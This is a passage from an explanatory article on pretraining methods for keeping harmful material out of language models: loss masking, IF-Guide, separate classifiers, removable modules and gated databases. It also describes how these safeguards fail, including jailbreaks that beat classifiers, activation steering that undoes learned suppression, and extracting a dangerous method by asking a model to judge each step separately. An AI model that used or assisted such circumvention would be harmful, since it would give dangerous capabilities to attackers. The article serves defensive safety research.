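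The advantage remained after the group fine-tuned the models as assistants. In a smaller experiment that varied the amount of toxic text, adding more improved the masked model's recognition of it, and the model's toxic output rose much less than with ordinary training. As a side effect, the unlikelihood version became slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts in the same style, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1 for the masked version.

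The group measured recognition with linear probes, so the results show that the models' activations contained the distinction. That is enough for building a moderation tool, but it doesn't show that an assistant would use the distinction when a user asked about a post.

#### The name test

In a second experiment, the group fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. GPT-4o judged the answers to questions about the authors.

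| Model | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The selective-loss models answered with "he" or "she" and rarely wrote a name, even though the question often supplied one. They also gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

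This result implies that if a developer masked the debtor's name in the debt notice, the model would avoid writing the name but could still describe the auction when an employer typed the name in. The developer would have to mask the words about the debt instead.

#### What masking leaves behind

Masked text still affects the weights as context. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about 10% of the words in a training set with wrong words that a small language model rated as plausible, which made the trained models worse at predicting clean text. Masking the loss at those positions repaired none of the damage. Keeping the loss but adding an input signal that marked each wrong word as unreliable repaired about 40% of it. The wrong words were plausible mistakes rather than abuse, but false claims about a minority can also sound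 plausible, and might damage a model in a similar way even if a developer masks them.

Yuan and colleagues also cite Kosireddy and Lucas, who found that a model's internal activations still encode the identity of masked tokens. This should make masking easier to undo than removal, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, supports that. Restoring medical knowledge took about four times as much fine-tuning text after they had removed the medical tokens as after they had only masked the loss on them.

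Masking can still make a large difference to behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained partly on text with a special "quarantine" marker throughout. Masking the loss on the marker, so that the models learned to react to it but not to write it, made them markedly safer after later fine-tuning on risky advice. The researchers don't yet understand why. Because they masked the marker and not the unsafe text, the result supports Wang and colleagues' method only indirectly.

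### Penalising the tokens that cause toxicity

*IF-GUIDE* also changes the loss token by token. It chooses the tokens by estimating whether training on them would make the model more likely to write toxic text later, rather than by using a classifier to label sentences as toxic.

The method has three steps:

1. The developer collects about 10,000 examples of toxic continuations, along with harmless ones, and computes which changes to the weights would make each kind more probable.
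2. An *influence function* then estimates how far each training token pushes the weights in the toxic direction rather than the harmless one. The developer selects the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training text.
3. The developer trains a model with the ordinary loss on all other tokens and the opposite loss on the selected ones:

loss = −[sum of log p over other tokens] + λ × [sum of log p over selected tokens]

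With λ = 1, lowering a selected token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces IF-Guide's loss by 4.6 but would reduce the unlikelihood loss by only 0.01. IF-Guide therefore keeps lowering the probability of tokens that are already improbable, long after the unlikelihood version has almost stopped. This may be one reason why IF-Guide does more damage to ordinary writing.

The researchers had a model with 1 billion weights continue each prompt 25 times. Without any safeguard, it produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of the prompts. Filtering out toxic documents reduced this to 36%, DPO to 43% and IF-Guide to 6.5%. But IF-Guide raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. When the researchers instead used it to fine-tune models that were already trained, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. Scoring 1 billion tokens with a model of this size would take 145 hours on one H100 chip, but a smaller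 model and other shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours.

The main experiments didn't test recognition, but an experiment on the model's activations provides some evidence about it. When the researchers shifted the activations of the IF-Guide model along a direction associated with toxicity, its output didn't become more toxic. When they shifted them in the opposite direction, which anyone with the weights could do, its toxicity scores rose to the maximum. The model had apparently learned to suppress toxic text, so it must still represent something about such text.

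### A separate classifier

A developer can also use a separate model for recognition. The developer filters harmful material out of the assistant's training data, trains a classifier on labelled examples of that material, and has the classifier check each request before it reaches the assistant and each answer before it reaches the user.

The classifier can be small. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text with one that has 224 million weights. On web pages, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose model with 395 million weights. But guarding an assistant is harder than filtering training data. The people who write medical web pages aren't trying to get past a classifier, but attackers are, and they can reword a request until one version works. Rathi and Radford note that jailbreaks that take few resources have beaten even the classifiers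 that guard leading companies' models. O'Brien and colleagues likewise expect classifiers to make attacks succeed much less often but not to stop them all.

Filtering the assistant's training data limits the damage when the classifier fails. If an attacker gets a question about the virus technique past the classifier, the assistant never learned the answer. Filtering helps less with abuse, because a filtered model can still form an insult from ordinary words.

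A separate classifier also avoids the weakness of probes on a filtered model, which are poor at telling removed subjects apart. If trained on the removed material, it could learn to distinguish a question about vaccines from a request for the dangerous technique.

The main drawback is that a classifier gives only a score, without an explanation. If a moderator asks why a post with an unfamiliar code word is hateful, the filtered assistant may not be able to say. A classifier that could explain its decisions would be another language model with the harmful material in its weights, and the developer would have to guard it too.

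### Parts of the network that can be removed

In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to restrict which weights a passage can change. Training uses the loss to compute the *gradient*, a list of changes to the weights, and gradient routing blocks some of those changes depending on the text. A developer can use this to make a model store most of what it learns about virology in one set of weights, and later delete those weights.

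#### One network with a reserved section

*Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested a version of this on Wikipedia's biology articles. In each layer of a model with 254 million weights, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Training on biology articles could change only the reserved weights. For a sample of other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles were used to train the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

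The method needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same quality on general text. Restoring the deleted knowledge took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology, as many as for a model trained on data with biology and related subjects filtered out. After unlearning with RMU, it took only 13 million.

Unlike filtering, the method also tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 1 million tokens. The labelled stories had made the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, so the unlabelled stories mostly changed those weights too. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them.

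#### A module for each subject

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four small modules to a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on a virology paper always changed the virology module but changed the shared network only half the time. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. A hospital's researchers could use a version with the virology module on, and the public could use the version with all four off.

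In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching modules off nearly matched data filtering, and both methods removed more as the models grew. When the group labelled only half the data, the modules removed much more than filtering did. The group measured what remained by how much training an ordinary model needs to predict text on the removed subjects equally well, which was 85% of its full training for the filtered model and 60% for the modular one.

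Even 60% is high for subjects the developer has supposedly removed, but the figure overstates how much virology the model knows, because much of the skill in predicting a virology paper comes from general scientific English. The group didn't test whether the models could answer questions, and they tried to restore the knowledge with only about 500,000 tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. They also point out that no method can cleanly separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

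Removable modules are better suited to giving different users different capabilities than to separating recognition from reproduction. A model with its virology module on can both recognize a dangerous method and describe it, and turning the module off makes it worse at both. But a developer could keep the full version private and use it to check the public's conversations with the reduced version. One training run would then produce both the assistant and its classifier.

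### A database for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest taking advantage of a weakness of filtering, which is that filtered models can still use information in the prompt. A company could keep the removed papers in a database and let the model search it only for trusted users. The company would have to verify who each user is, find the relevant passages and add them to the prompt. Like an archive, it could give each person access to different records and log who read what.

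They didn't test such a system. For the experiment with biology abstracts, they designed questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract. High scores therefore show that the filtered models could find a fact in a short text, but not that they could compare ten papers on a virus and spot an error in one. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that a model may gain less from material added after pretraining than from material present throughout. A removable module might therefore serve a vaccine researcher better than a database would.

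A related design pretrains the model to look up facts in a database. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes software that extracts facts from the training text and stores each one as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Duluth lynching, year, 1920". The researchers insert a database lookup where the fact appears in the text and leave the returned value out of the loss, so the model learns to look up the year without being trained to produce it. They built this for ordinary facts, but a developer could use it for sensitive ones and delete or correct an entry without changing any weights.

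### Where the harmful material ends up

| Design | Where the material is | Who can use it | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective loss | In the weights, learned as context | Every user, through the model's explanations | Fine-tuning could teach the model to write it |
| IF-Guide | Partly in the weights, under a learned suppression | Few users in ordinary use | Changing the activations can undo the suppression |
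| Separate classifier | In the classifier and its training data | The developer | Anyone can run the assistant without the classifier |
| Removable module | Mostly in the module | Users for whom the developer switches it on | The developer can delete the module first |
| Gated database | In the database | Approved users | The database stays private, but users can supply their own documents |

A developer who publishes a model's weights has more reason to keep the harmful material in a separate module or database, which can be withheld. This protects the public only while the module or database stays secret, and anyone who stole it would get the dangerous knowledge in a compact form.

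#### The four examples

Selective loss suits the forum post best. The model could read the abuse and learn from the replies to it, with little training in writing abuse itself. A company that runs its own model could add a classifier to catch any abuse the model still produces. If the company published the weights, anyone could still fine-tune the model on insults, as they could with a filtered model.

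Selective loss is a poor choice for the virus paper. The results, discussion and later papers would reveal much of the technique even if a developer masked every sentence describing it. The name test shows that a model can learn a lot about something it is never trained to name. A removable module or a gated database would keep the technique available to vaccine researchers, and deleting the module before release would keep most of it out of a public model. If almost nobody has a legitimate need for the technique, filtering is simpler and leaves no module or database that could be stolen.

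A model should be able to say what happened in Duluth, so a developer could mask only the lynching caption's description of the bodies and train normally on the date, the place, the popularity of the postcards and a historian's commentary. The model would then recognise the caption if someone posted it as a joke, and could explain the crime without dwelling on the bodies.

A database entry would be best for the debt notice, because the company could delete it when the person complained. Deleting it would work only if the software had moved every copy of the fact out of the ordinary training text. A whole module for one person's debt would be excessive, although Roland and colleagues describe work by Ghosal and colleagues that confines many individual facts to removable weights.

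### Can a model understand what it can't produce?

A sceptic could argue that these designs only hide the ability to produce harm, because deep understanding includes that ability. A model that can explain exactly why an insult hurts can also choose the words for one, and a model that can assess whether a laboratory method would work can also identify which steps work.

The argument is convincing for the virus technique. Suppose a method has ten steps, an attacker can think of five versions of each, and only one version of each step works. There are almost 10 million possible combinations, but if a model will assess each step separately, the attacker can find the right one with at most 50 questions. Expert judgement about a dangerous method is therefore unsafe even if the model never writes an instruction. Recognising a dangerous subject can be fairly safe, because a classifier that only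 detects the subject flags wrong methods as readily as right ones, which makes it much less useful to the attacker.

The evidence suggests that recognising abuse can be partly separated from writing it. Bayes' rule implies that someone can combine a good recogniser with a fluent model to produce insults, but only deliberately. Wang and colleagues' models recognised toxicity better than a model with ordinary training and wrote less of it. Orgad and colleagues' altered assistants likewise kept their ability to explain harm. Both results show a change in the models' usual behaviour, but neither shows that the models became unable to write abuse, and fine-tuning largely reversed the change in Orgad and colleagues' assistants.

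A company that serves a model to the public mainly needs it not to abuse people by default or after a simple jailbreak, so changing its normal behaviour may be enough. Wang and colleagues haven't yet shown that their method withstands simple jailbreaks. They started from a partly trained model and left jailbreaks to future work, because testing them properly would require control over all the pretraining data.
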